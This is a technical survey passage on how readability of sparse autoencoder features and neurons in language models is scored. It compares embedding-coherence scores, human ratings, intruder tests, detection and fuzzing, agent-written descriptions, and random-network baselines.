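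The threshold of 0.9 is easier to meet than it sounds, because alpha rises with the number of subsets. With ten subsets of equal variance, an alpha of 0.9 requires an average correlation of about 0.47 between any two of them, and an alpha of 0.97 corresponds to about 0.76. The input-side EmbCos score had a lower alpha in a later layer of Pythia-70M (0.94) and in the middle layer of GPT-2 small (0.85). The 0.85 is below the threshold Li and colleagues set, and implies an average correlation of only about 0.36 between subsets. Anyone who uses the score on a new model should therefore use plenty of text and repeat this test.

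### How well the scores match human ratings

Three people from the researchers' institution rated the readability of all 200 units from 1 to 5, scoring the input and output sides separately. They did not know which units were neurons and which were SAE features, and had up to five minutes for each unit. They were told to count a list as readable if its tokens shared a topic, a grammatical role or a form, such as all being endings for the same word.

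The raters agreed well with one another. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order, averaged 0.77 on the input side and 0.75 on the output side. Ignoring ties, 0.77 means two raters put about 88 percent of pairs in the same order.

| Score | Input: Kendall | Input: Pearson | Input: Spearman | Output: Kendall | Output: Pearson | Output: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
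| GPT-4 description score | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| EmbDist, input list | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| EmbCos, input list | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| EmbDist, output list | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| EmbCos, output list | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The table gives each score's correlation with the human ratings. On the input side, EmbCos and the GPT-4 score correlate about equally well with the ratings. Li and colleagues say that EmbCos correlates more strongly, which is true for two of the three coefficients, but the differences are well within sampling error for 200 units. The reason to prefer EmbCos is that it costs less. The GPT-4 score cost them about a dollar per unit, so scoring a dictionary of 131,000 features would cost about $131,000. On the output side, the GPT-4 score has almost no correlation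 with the ratings, because it concerns only when a unit fires.

EmbCos still falls somewhat short of a human rater. Its τ of 0.56 means it orders about 78 percent of pairs the way people do. Part of the gap may come from lists with a grammatical or structural pattern. Raters were instructed to accept these lists, but the words in them need not have similar embeddings.

More importantly, the raters judged the token lists, the same material from which EmbCos is computed. The correlation therefore shows that EmbCos scores a list of words roughly as people do, but not that the list is a fair summary of the feature. Matching the raters was harder for the GPT-4 score, which came from descriptions of whole passages and predictions of activations rather than from word lists, so its near tie with EmbCos is more impressive than it looks from the numbers alone.

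The 200 units were also half neurons and half SAE features. If features have both higher ratings and higher cosines than neurons, this difference alone produces some correlation. The correlation could be lower among SAE features only, where most people would use the score.

### SAE features, neurons and one supervised concept

Li and colleagues used the scores to compare the three kinds of concept covered by their definition. They trained their SAE on the model's MLP activations, with a dictionary eight times as wide as the activations. For the supervised concept, they trained a TCAV classifier to distinguish the model's activations on harmful questions from its activations on random text.

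On average, SAE features did better than neurons on every measure, including the human ratings. The TCAV concept did better than the average SAE feature on the same measures. The top tokens give an impression of the range:

| Unit | Some top tokens, input side | Some top tokens, output side |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV concept | sensitive, fraudulent, violence, stealing, hatred | assassination, illegal, prosecution, unlawful |
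| SAE feature from the top tenth | north, west, east, South, northern | ward, bound, ampton, coast |
| SAE feature from the bottom tenth | task, carbohydrates, radiation, musician | answer, tumor, disambiguation, stream |
| One of the best neurons | gap, going, 3, maybe, True | ters, right, uki, ecycle |

The difference between the two SAE features is as striking as the difference between the best feature and the neuron. An average over a dictionary doesn't show how much individual features differ, so someone who plans to use particular features needs their individual scores.

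The direction feature's input and output sides fit together. The tokens it promotes look odd as a list, but most of them can continue a word or phrase that begins with a direction, as in "northward", "southbound" and "Southampton". Across the 200 units, however, the input and output EmbCos scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.06. The scores were also weakly related to measures of how much a unit affects the model's output, with correlations between 0 and 0.3.

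The result for TCAV is weak evidence that supervised concepts are more readable in general. The researchers tested one concept, which they chose in advance and trained on questions that already shared a theme, and compared it with the average of 100 random features. The direction feature might well have matched it. A fair comparison would test many supervised concepts, each against the best SAE feature for the same idea.

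Human ratings also differed less between the three methods than the automatic scores did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the raters, who rarely used the ends of the 1-to-5 scale. That may be right, but the same pattern has appeared in topic modeling, where it turned out to be a problem with the automatic scores.

### What went wrong with coherence in topic modeling

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none tested the claim with a systematic human evaluation. Most used NPMI (normalized pointwise mutual information), a variant of UCI that divides the logarithm by −log P(x, y) to keep the score within fixed limits.

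To test whether NPMI deserved this trust, they trained one classical and two neural topic models on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. At least fifteen crowdworkers judged each topic, either by rating how related its words were or by trying to find an intruder word. The neural model D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI. With human judges, it did better than the classical model on the intruder task but worse on ratings.

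NPMI's correlation with human judgments of individual topics ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the text used to count word pairs. The UCI and UMass scores, which Li and colleagues dropped as unreliable, also had low correlations with human judgments. Hoyle and colleagues drew pairs of random samples from their topics and treated each pair as the output of two competing models. Between 31 and 48 percent of the significant differences in NPMI had no equivalent in the human scores. With the best automatic score and setting, the figure was still about one in five.

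One reason is that automatic coherence scores tend to be higher for narrow, specialized topics. Fewer people tended to say they knew a topic's words when its score was higher (a correlation of −0.29). People were familiar with the words over 90 percent of the time for two of the models, but only 70 percent of the time for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "otc", "nyse" and "6mo". It had an NPMI of 0.56, among the highest, but an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. A topic with "medicaid", "medicare", "hospitals" and "uninsured" had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8.

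The narrow topics may have been good despite their low ratings. In the earnings topic, 77 percent of people still found the intruder, and a financial analyst might have rated it highly. Similarly, an SAE feature for some detail of organic chemistry may be readable to a chemist. Three raters with a high school level of English, as in Li and colleagues' study, cannot tell us whether such a feature is readable to an expert.

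It is unclear how far these findings apply to EmbCos. On individual items, EmbCos agrees with human ratings better than NPMI does, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70 on the input side, and it does not require related words to occur close together. But word embeddings have much in common with co-occurrence counts, since models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear. For this reason, Hoyle and colleagues suspected that topic models built on embeddings could achieve a high NPMI without giving people a better account of the documents. Li and colleagues also did not test whether EmbCos picks the more readable of two SAEs, the kind of decision for which NPMI proved unreliable.

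### The same measure on larger models

The human ratings cover a single layer of a model with 70 million parameters. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied the same calculation to much larger models, computing the average cosine between a feature's top ten tokens for SAEs on Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the tokens from the weights alone, using the tokens a feature promotes most for the output side and the tokens whose embeddings best match the feature's encoder row for the input side.

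They combined the cosine with two other measures, chosen from 23 candidates. These were how similarly the ten tokens are spelled and how strongly the feature concentrates its effect on a few tokens. A feature counted as "semantic" only if it passed a threshold on all three measures. By this definition, about a quarter of the Gemma features and 21 percent of the Llama features were semantic on the output side.

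These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. None of the three measures has a natural gap between good and bad features, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In that layer, half of the features would pass if the three measures always agreed, and one in eight would pass if they were unrelated. Looser thresholds raise the Gemma figure to about 50 percent, and stricter ones lower it to 10 percent. The result therefore does not show that a quarter of features are meaningful.

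As a check, they showed Llama 3 70B the top five tokens of each feature and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. The model's answers agreed closely with the thresholds (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.83). However, the sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, and leaving out the ones in between makes agreement easier. The model also saw only the word lists, as the human raters did in the earlier study.

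The share of features that passed varied greatly with layer depth. In Gemma, many features passed in the early layers, fewer in the middle and more again near the end. In Llama, almost no early features passed on the output side, but over half did in the last layer. The input side showed the opposite trend, so scoring only the output side of an early Llama layer would miss many features that clearly respond to particular words. In Gemma, features that failed the tests tended to be more involved in the next layer's attention, which suggests that some of them have functions that a list of words cannot describe.

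Both studies took the embeddings from the model they were analyzing. This is convenient, but it makes scores hard to compare between models, since a cosine of 0.4 may be high in one model and ordinary in another. It also means that some of the coherence among the tokens a feature promotes comes from how those tokens were selected. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the tokens a feature promotes most are largely those whose embeddings point in a similar direction to the feature. If ten embeddings each have a cosine of 0.5 with the feature's direction and nothing else in common, their average cosine with one another is 0.25. An independent embedding model would avoid this selection effect, though it might not have vectors for fragments such as "ampton".

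### What raises the score, and what leaves it unchanged

Spelling variants can score high without sharing much meaning. Liu and Deng give the top tokens for eight Gemma features that passed their tests. One promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and similar fragments, with an average cosine of 0.48. Another promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", which most people would consider a better concept, but its average is 0.42. A third promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages, including Korean and Thai. Its meaning is very clear, but its cosine is only 0.36, the second lowest of the eight. The highest, 0.52, belongs to a feature that promotes "trusted" and "Trust" together with "distrust" and "mistrust". Words on the same subject can thus have similar embeddings even when their meanings are opposite.

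A broad concept has more varied examples than a narrow one, so it will usually score lower. A feature for the word "north" should outscore a feature for directions, which should outscore a feature for geography. Wider dictionaries tend to have narrower features, so the score is a poor basis for choosing between dictionaries of different widths. Topic modelers partly address this problem by reporting the diversity of topics alongside their coherence, so that a model cannot do well by repeating a few narrow themes. Girrbach and Akata did this for their SAE topics. A similar measure of feature diversity would make a dictionary's average coherence easier to interpret.

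Features defined by grammar or by distant context are likely to score too low. If a feature fired on the first noun after a preposition, or on any word inside a quotation, its top tokens would be unrelated words, although a person who saw the full passages could quickly grasp the rule. Looking for important context words helps only when those words resemble one another. Such a feature can sometimes score better on the tokens it promotes, as with the one in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation.

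A coherence score also does not change when a feature misses cases. Suppose a JumpReLU feature fires on every direction word in a corpus, and its ten strongest tokens include "north", "west" and "east". If its threshold is then raised until it fires on only one direction word in ten, its sensitivity falls from 100 percent to 10. But the input list and its score stay the same as long as the strongest examples of those ten tokens still clear the threshold. The output score depends only on the feature's direction, so it would stay the same even if the feature never fired. Finding the missing 90 percent requires starting with text that contains direction words and checking whether the feature fires on it.

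## Scoring with a judge: intruder tests and written descriptions

Features can be tested more fully than with a coherence score by having a judge, usually a language model and sometimes a person, read whole passages. The score measures how well the judge can tell text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. The judge can work from examples alone or from a written description of the feature. Examples test the feature more directly, because a description may be wrong. But people who use SAEs mostly read descriptions, so they need testing too.

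### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose adapted the intruder task from topic modeling to whole passages. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature at strengths from the same decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. In the first four, marks show which tokens activate the feature, while the intruder has about as many marks on randomly chosen tokens. The feature's score is the share of trials in which the judge finds the intruder, averaged over the deciles, and random guessing would score 20 percent.

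Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time overall, and 78 percent when the passages came from the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. This is high given how noisy the human scores were. People saw only about 10 to 20 trials per feature, and with 15 trials, the score of a feature whose true score is 65 percent has a standard error of 12 points. Claude mostly found the intruder less often than people did, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns people cannot see. A weaker judge would have given very different scores, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 percent of the time. The comparison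 is limited, however, because the human scores came from just two SAE researchers working on one small model.

The judge was less accurate at weak activations, as with other methods, but its accuracy on the most readable features stayed above 75 percent at every activation strength. Paulo and Belrose then changed the task so that all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. If a feature only indicated whether a concept was present, passages from different deciles would look alike, and the judge would have to guess. If its strength measured a degree, such as how angry a text is, the judge should easily tell distant deciles apart, whether the odd passage came from the higher or the lower one.

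When four passages came from the top decile of a feature's activations and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51 percent of the time. When four passages that activated the feature weakly appeared with one that activated it strongly, the model was right only about 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. This is probably because strongly activating passages resemble one another, while weakly activating ones are varied. Among four varied passages, the strong one may look the most typical, so the judge picks one of the others.

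A feature can score well on an intruder test and still have more than one meaning. Suppose a feature has two unrelated meanings, each accounting for half of its activations, and the judge recognizes both. The feature's four passages show each meaning twice in three out of eight trials and all share one meaning in one out of eight. In both cases, the intruder is the only passage without a match. In the other half of the trials, three passages share one meaning and the fourth has the other, so the judge has to guess between the fourth and the intruder. The expected accuracy is 75 percent, which is above the human average across all 56 features.

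### Comparing passages by their embeddings

The intruder task needs a capable language model. Paulo and Belrose also tried a much cheaper method, example embedding scoring, in which a model with only 22 million parameters turns each passage into a single vector. For a new passage q, they compute

c(q) = (average cosine between q and passages that activate the feature) − (average cosine between q and passages that don't)

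If a feature's passages resemble one another, c should be higher for new passages that activate it than for passages that don't. The feature's score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage has a higher c than a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

This score correlates with human intruder accuracy at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for a language model doing the intruder task. The language model had the advantage of doing the same task as the people, but a more basic problem, according to Paulo and Belrose, is that the vector describes the whole passage and the small model probably does not understand the marks around the activating tokens. If a feature fires on "because", a reader who sees the word marked in a passage about football and in another about tax law understands the connection immediately, but the two passages have very different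 embeddings. EmbCos has the opposite weakness, since it compares a feature's top tokens and ignores most of the surrounding text.

### From simulation to yes-or-no questions

The oldest way to score a written description is simulation, the OpenAI procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2023. The judge predicts from the description how strongly the unit fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

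Suppose the actual strengths on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2. If the judge predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.94. If the judge places the 8 one token earlier, the correlation is −0.34, even though the judge correctly predicted that the feature would fire in this passage.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually apply it to only a few passages per feature. Paulo and colleagues argued that for SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all text, whether a feature activates matters more than how strongly. They proposed four scores that need less compute and use the description as a rule for separating passages that activate the feature from those that don't.

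In detection, the judge reads the description and five unmarked passages, and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether all the marked tokens fit the description. For both tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active passages, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones, and reported the judge's accuracy.

The other two scores do not require the judge to answer questions. Surprisal scoring uses the probability that a language model gives to a passage x after reading a description z, compared with its probability after an uninformative description z₀ ("Various unrelated sentences"):

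information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

Surprisal scoring tests whether a description helps a language model predict the text of passages that activate the feature more than the text of passages that don't. Embedding scoring turns the description and the passages into vectors and uses the cosine similarity between them to predict which passages activate the feature. Both scores are AUROCs.

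Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Score | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |

Embedding scoring would cost only about $50 because it uses a small model. The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, which companies with closed models usually do not provide.

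### Why the scores disagree

To compare the scores with human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 4 how well 81 descriptions fit passages. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). The top rating meant that a description "describes the activation of the tokens". This wording may have favored fuzzing and simulation, the two scores that depend on individual tokens.

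Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, and surprisal scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with embedding scores. Simulation and surprisal scores were barely correlated (0.15). Detection scores correlated strongly with both fuzzing (0.73) and embedding (0.71) scores.

One feature's description, for example, covered verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge could see that a marked "is" fitted. But its detection score was 0.43, since nearly every passage contains such a verb and the description didn't help the judge decide which passages would activate the feature.

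Another description, of web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily distinguish marked links from other marked text, but could not predict which part of a link would activate the feature. The description is good for most purposes, so its low simulation score is misleading.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. Fuzzing and detection are a sensible minimum, because a large gap between the two scores shows whether the description is vague about the words or about the context.

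### The score in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included a version of detection among the standard tests in *SAEBench*. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives the steps. For each feature, the program collects 29 windows of 21 tokens each. Twelve are the strongest examples, seven are sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten are random. GPT-4o mini writes a description from ten of the strongest windows and five of the weighted ones, with the activating tokens marked. It then receives the description and the other 14 windows, shuffled and unmarked, and lists those it predicts will activate the feature. The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly.

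Karvonen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 features per SAE, which takes about nine minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Using only 14 windows per feature saves time but makes each feature's score less reliable. A score of 0.86 has a standard error of about nine points. A description can also score 0.86 (12 correct answers out of 14) if it fits the two strongest windows and neither of the weighted ones, which means it misses half of the test passages on which the feature fires.

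Averages over 1,000 features are much more precise, but Karvonen and colleagues note that description scores have often failed to distinguish between SAE designs. In their own tests, the average score generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while most designs became clearly worse on feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one does. Description scores can therefore rise even as features miss more of the cases they should cover.

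### What a score of 0.9 means for a rare feature

Suppose a judge uses a feature's description to predict which passages activate the feature, and it correctly classifies 90 percent of active passages and 90 percent of inactive ones. On a balanced test, with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 90 percent. Now suppose the feature fires on one passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, 100 are active and 99,900 are not. The judge labels 90 of the active passages and 9,990 of the inactive ones as active, so fewer than 1 percent of the passages it labels active actually activate the feature.

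Half of the judge's picks would be right only if it wrongly picked no more than 90 of the 99,900 inactive passages, or about 0.09 percent. A test with 100 inactive passages cannot measure an error rate that small. If the judge makes no mistakes on all 100, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). At that error rate, only about 3 percent of its picks would be right.

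This matters a great deal to someone who uses the description to predict when a feature will fire, but less to someone who looks up a feature after it has fired to learn what it probably means. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier experiment in which they replaced features' real activations with a language model's predictions while the model being studied ran. The results were mostly negative, and false alarms on rare features are one plausible reason.

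A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly on one language. The descriptions of these features had median scores of 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, which are typical values. On average, the feature fired on 85 percent of the examples the judge picked, but the judge picked only 64 percent of the examples on which the feature fired.

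That 64 percent measures how much of the feature's activity the description covers, not the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of text fitting the description on which the feature fires. If the feature failed to fire on a fitting passage, these tests would count the judge's match as a false alarm. They seldom reveal such misses, though, because random inactive passages rarely contain the concept.

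### Three reasons for a low score

A low description score can mean that the feature is unreadable, the description is bad, or the judge is weak. Changing the feature, description, or judge one at a time helps to identify the cause.

The judge is the easiest to check, because a stronger model or a person can rate the same passages against the same descriptions. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with GPT-4o in rating whether passages expressed a described concept. Of the passages that GPT-4o considered clear examples, GPT-4o mini agreed on 79 percent and Llama 3.2 1B on only 21 percent. With Llama 3.2 1B as the judge, many good descriptions would have scored poorly.

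To test the description, one can keep the features and the judge fixed and write new descriptions. Puri and colleagues did this for an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, using three measures:

- Clarity: a language model writes text that fits the description. The score is high if this text activates the feature more strongly than random text does.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates whether natural passages express the concept. The score is high if the ones that do activate the feature more strongly than the ones that don't.
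- Purity: this uses the same ratings, and is high if nearly all the strongest activations are on passages that express the concept.

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Newly written | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Since the features were the same, the differences must come from the descriptions. A published score is therefore only a lower limit on how readable a feature is. Average clarity also varied with the model that wrote the descriptions, from 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B to 0.61 with GPT-4o. More examples in the prompt helped a little.

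Comparing a feature's scores across the measures can show what is wrong. One feature activated on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages that activated it contained the word, but clarity was low because most text about belts does not activate it. A feature with several meanings can have low purity even when its description fits its main meaning, because other text also activates it.

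Descriptions of this kind may be a common problem for SAE features. Puri and colleagues found a group of features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The descriptions of these features were roughly right, but not precise enough to produce text that activates them. Clarity was also lower for a dictionary of about 65,000 features (0.46) than for one with 16,000 (0.57), which seems to conflict with the higher SAEBench scores of wider dictionaries. A likely reason is that a roughly correct description is enough for a judge to reject random passages, but writing text that activates a narrow feature requires a precise one.

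An intruder test helps tell a bad description from an unreadable feature, because it uses no description. If people find the intruder easily but detection scores are low, the description is probably bad. The feature may also have a meaning people can recognize but not put into a few words, and Paulo and Belrose argue that such a feature should still count as interpretable. If both people and strong models fail the intruder test, the feature is probably unreadable from passages of the length used in the test, although it may still have a clear effect on the model's output.

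### Descriptions in a structured language

Restricting the language of descriptions can make them more precise. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language for this, modeled on the patterns programmers use to search text. A "symbol" stands for an exact string, a "lexeme" for all forms of a word, and a "field" for a category, such as colors. These can be put in sequence, joined as alternatives, or limited to a context such as politics. A feature that fires on times of day followed by "p.m." is described as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

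GPT-4o mini described features of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B in this language and in ordinary English. The structured descriptions did about as well as the English ones on detection, fuzzing and the FADE measures. They were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard English-language methods. When GPT-4o mini described the same feature from different samples of its examples, the structured descriptions were identical 34 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent and 0 percent for the English methods, although two English sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing.

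Boggust and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help people. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features and asked for three phrases that would activate each feature, plus one near miss that would not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. This is a stronger test than asking people whether a description seems right, because the score is computed from the feature's activations.

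For nine of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the structured description as with the English one. For the "p.m." feature, everyone who saw the structured version included "p.m." in their phrases, while one person who read the English version took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m." But the structured version could be too brief. A feature for days of the week fired strongly only when the day was part of a full sentence, but the description `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write just "Monday".

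The study was small, all participants worked at the same institution as the researchers, and both kinds of description were accurate for the features used. It therefore shows that the format can help when the description is right, but not that people would do well with a typical feature. The format also does not solve the problem of features with several meanings, since some of these features produced long lists of unrelated alternatives.

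### Descriptions written by agents

Newer systems let the language model test its descriptions by running experiments, rather than only writing them from examples. In Han, Xu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2025), GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. It then writes text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. It can accept more than one, which is useful for features with several meanings.

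For example, Neuronpedia described one feature of Qwen3-4B as firing on English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not fire when the agent tried "won't" and "don't", and the final description covered only "can't". The strongest examples would all have fitted the broader description, so reading more of them could not have revealed the mistake.

Han and colleagues compared their descriptions with Neuronpedia's, using ten features from each of four layers in each of three models. Their descriptions had higher generative accuracy, which measures how reliably text written from a description activates the feature, in all 12 comparisons. For example, they scored 0.80 against Neuronpedia's 0.30 in layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, and 0.28 against 0.09 in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B. The improvement was much smaller for predictions on existing text, where accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, compared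 with 0.52 to 0.70 for Neuronpedia's descriptions. The agent had practiced the first task while writing the descriptions, which probably explains part of the difference between the two improvements.

A narrow description can also do well on generated text without covering everything the feature responds to. If a feature fires on all colors, text generated from a description that mentions only red will still activate it every time. Overly broad descriptions can do well on detection, at least when the inactive passages are random, because they still fit all the active ones. A good description should pass both kinds of test.

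The most recent of these agents, DAFI, uses a score that includes near misses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have a language model write prompts that fit the description and related prompts that fall just outside it. Coverage is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that don't. The input score combines them:

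input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

If every fitting prompt activates the feature but half of the near misses do too, the score is 0.67, lower than the ordinary average of 0.75. The agent revises the description for up to ten rounds. It also describes what the feature promotes in the output and how this relates to the input.

DAFI's input score on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B was 91.4 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for SAGE. The comparison favors DAFI because it uses this same score as feedback when revising descriptions, but its descriptions already scored 82.1 percent before any revision. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0 percent on 25 features when it had no spending limit, but it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, compared with about 0.76 million for DAFI.

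DAFI can also start without a collection of examples. It inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. Descriptions that began this way scored 88.5 percent after revision. This method is useful for features that rarely fire in a corpus, but a short template will not activate a feature that depends on a long context unless the agent adds that context.

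Coverage comes closer to measuring sensitivity than any of the scores that start from the feature's own activations. But the prompts are examples that a language model generates as typical, so a feature could fire on all the obvious examples of a concept and still miss many of the less obvious ones in ordinary text. Liu and colleagues also recalculate the activation threshold for each description. Revising a description can hide misses too, by making it narrower. If a feature described as firing on contractions fires only on "can't", the agent narrows the description to "can't", and the score no longer counts "won't" and "don't" as misses.

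### Which score to use

| Question | Score that answers it | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Do the passages that activate the feature have something recognizable in common? | Intruder test | A second clear meaning; cases the feature misses |
| Does the description identify the right kind of passage? | Detection | An overly broad description, if the inactive passages are random |
| Does it identify the right tokens? | Fuzzing | The context those tokens need |
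| Does it predict the strength on each token? | Simulation | A description that is right about the passage but not the exact token |
| Is it roughly on the right topic, at low cost? | Embedding or surprisal | Features for grammar or single words |
| Does text that fits the description activate the feature? | Clarity, generative accuracy or coverage | Other text that activates it; unusual cases of the concept |
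| Is the feature silent on text just outside the description? | Boundary rejection | Near misses that the language model did not think of |
| How often is a prediction from the description right in ordinary text? | Precision at the feature's natural frequency | Active passages that the description misses |

Token use limits which methods are practical for a whole dictionary. Detection on 100 passages takes about 17,000 tokens per feature. DAFI takes about 45 times as many, or around 12 billion tokens for a dictionary of 16,000 features. A reasonable compromise is to run detection and fuzzing on a random sample of the dictionary, with near misses among the inactive passages, and to use DAFI only for the features that someone intends to rely on.

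## Checking scores against random baselines

A high readability score shows that the text activating a feature has a recognizable pattern, but not where the pattern comes from. Text has a lot of structure of its own, so an SAE might find readable features even in a model that had learned nothing. To test this, researchers compute the same score for SAE features from a model with random weights. They can also keep the real model and make part of the SAE random, which tests whether the score depends on training the dictionary properly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that these two controls address different reasons features might look interpretable.

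### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
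| Step 0 | the model's original random starting values | also starting values |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | random in the same way |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | learned |
| Control | learned | a new random vector each time a token occurs |

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and then judged whether marked tokens fitted the descriptions, a test called fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well.

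The gap was wider in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the overall pattern. Heap and colleagues also tested a tiny dictionary on Pythia-1B, twice as wide as the activations and with four features active per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the normal dictionary, but its description scores were similar.

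### Why a random network gives readable features

Many of the features from random networks respond to a single word. One fired on "small", another on "tasks", and a third on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company. Such features can arise because a random network is still a fixed function. A token that always has the same embedding affects the activations in a consistent way, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. In the control, tokens have no consistent embedding, and the readable features disappear.

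Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the embeddings already combine many sparse properties, and random layers preserve this structure. Suppose an embedding is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of strengths that are mostly close to zero, the columns of D are directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

A linear layer changes the directions but not the strengths z, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real layers are not purely linear, but in a small simulation the structure also remained after the data passed through a random network with a ReLU.

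The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues created artificial data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, and unstructured noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At first, SAEs could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues do not know which explanation matters more for language models. The control suggests that sparsity alone does not make features readable, since they also need a consistent link to the text.

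### What an average score leaves out

These results don't show that SAE features from trained models are meaningless. A feature that fires on "small" is readable even in a random network, and it deserves its high score. But a high score doesn't show that the model has learned a concept. If training adds more abstract features, an average score may not reveal them, because it gives equal credit to a feature for "small" and one for economic development.

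To look for this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. For each feature, they computed the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. If all of it falls on "small", H is 0. If it is spread equally over eight tokens, H is ln 8, or about 2.1.

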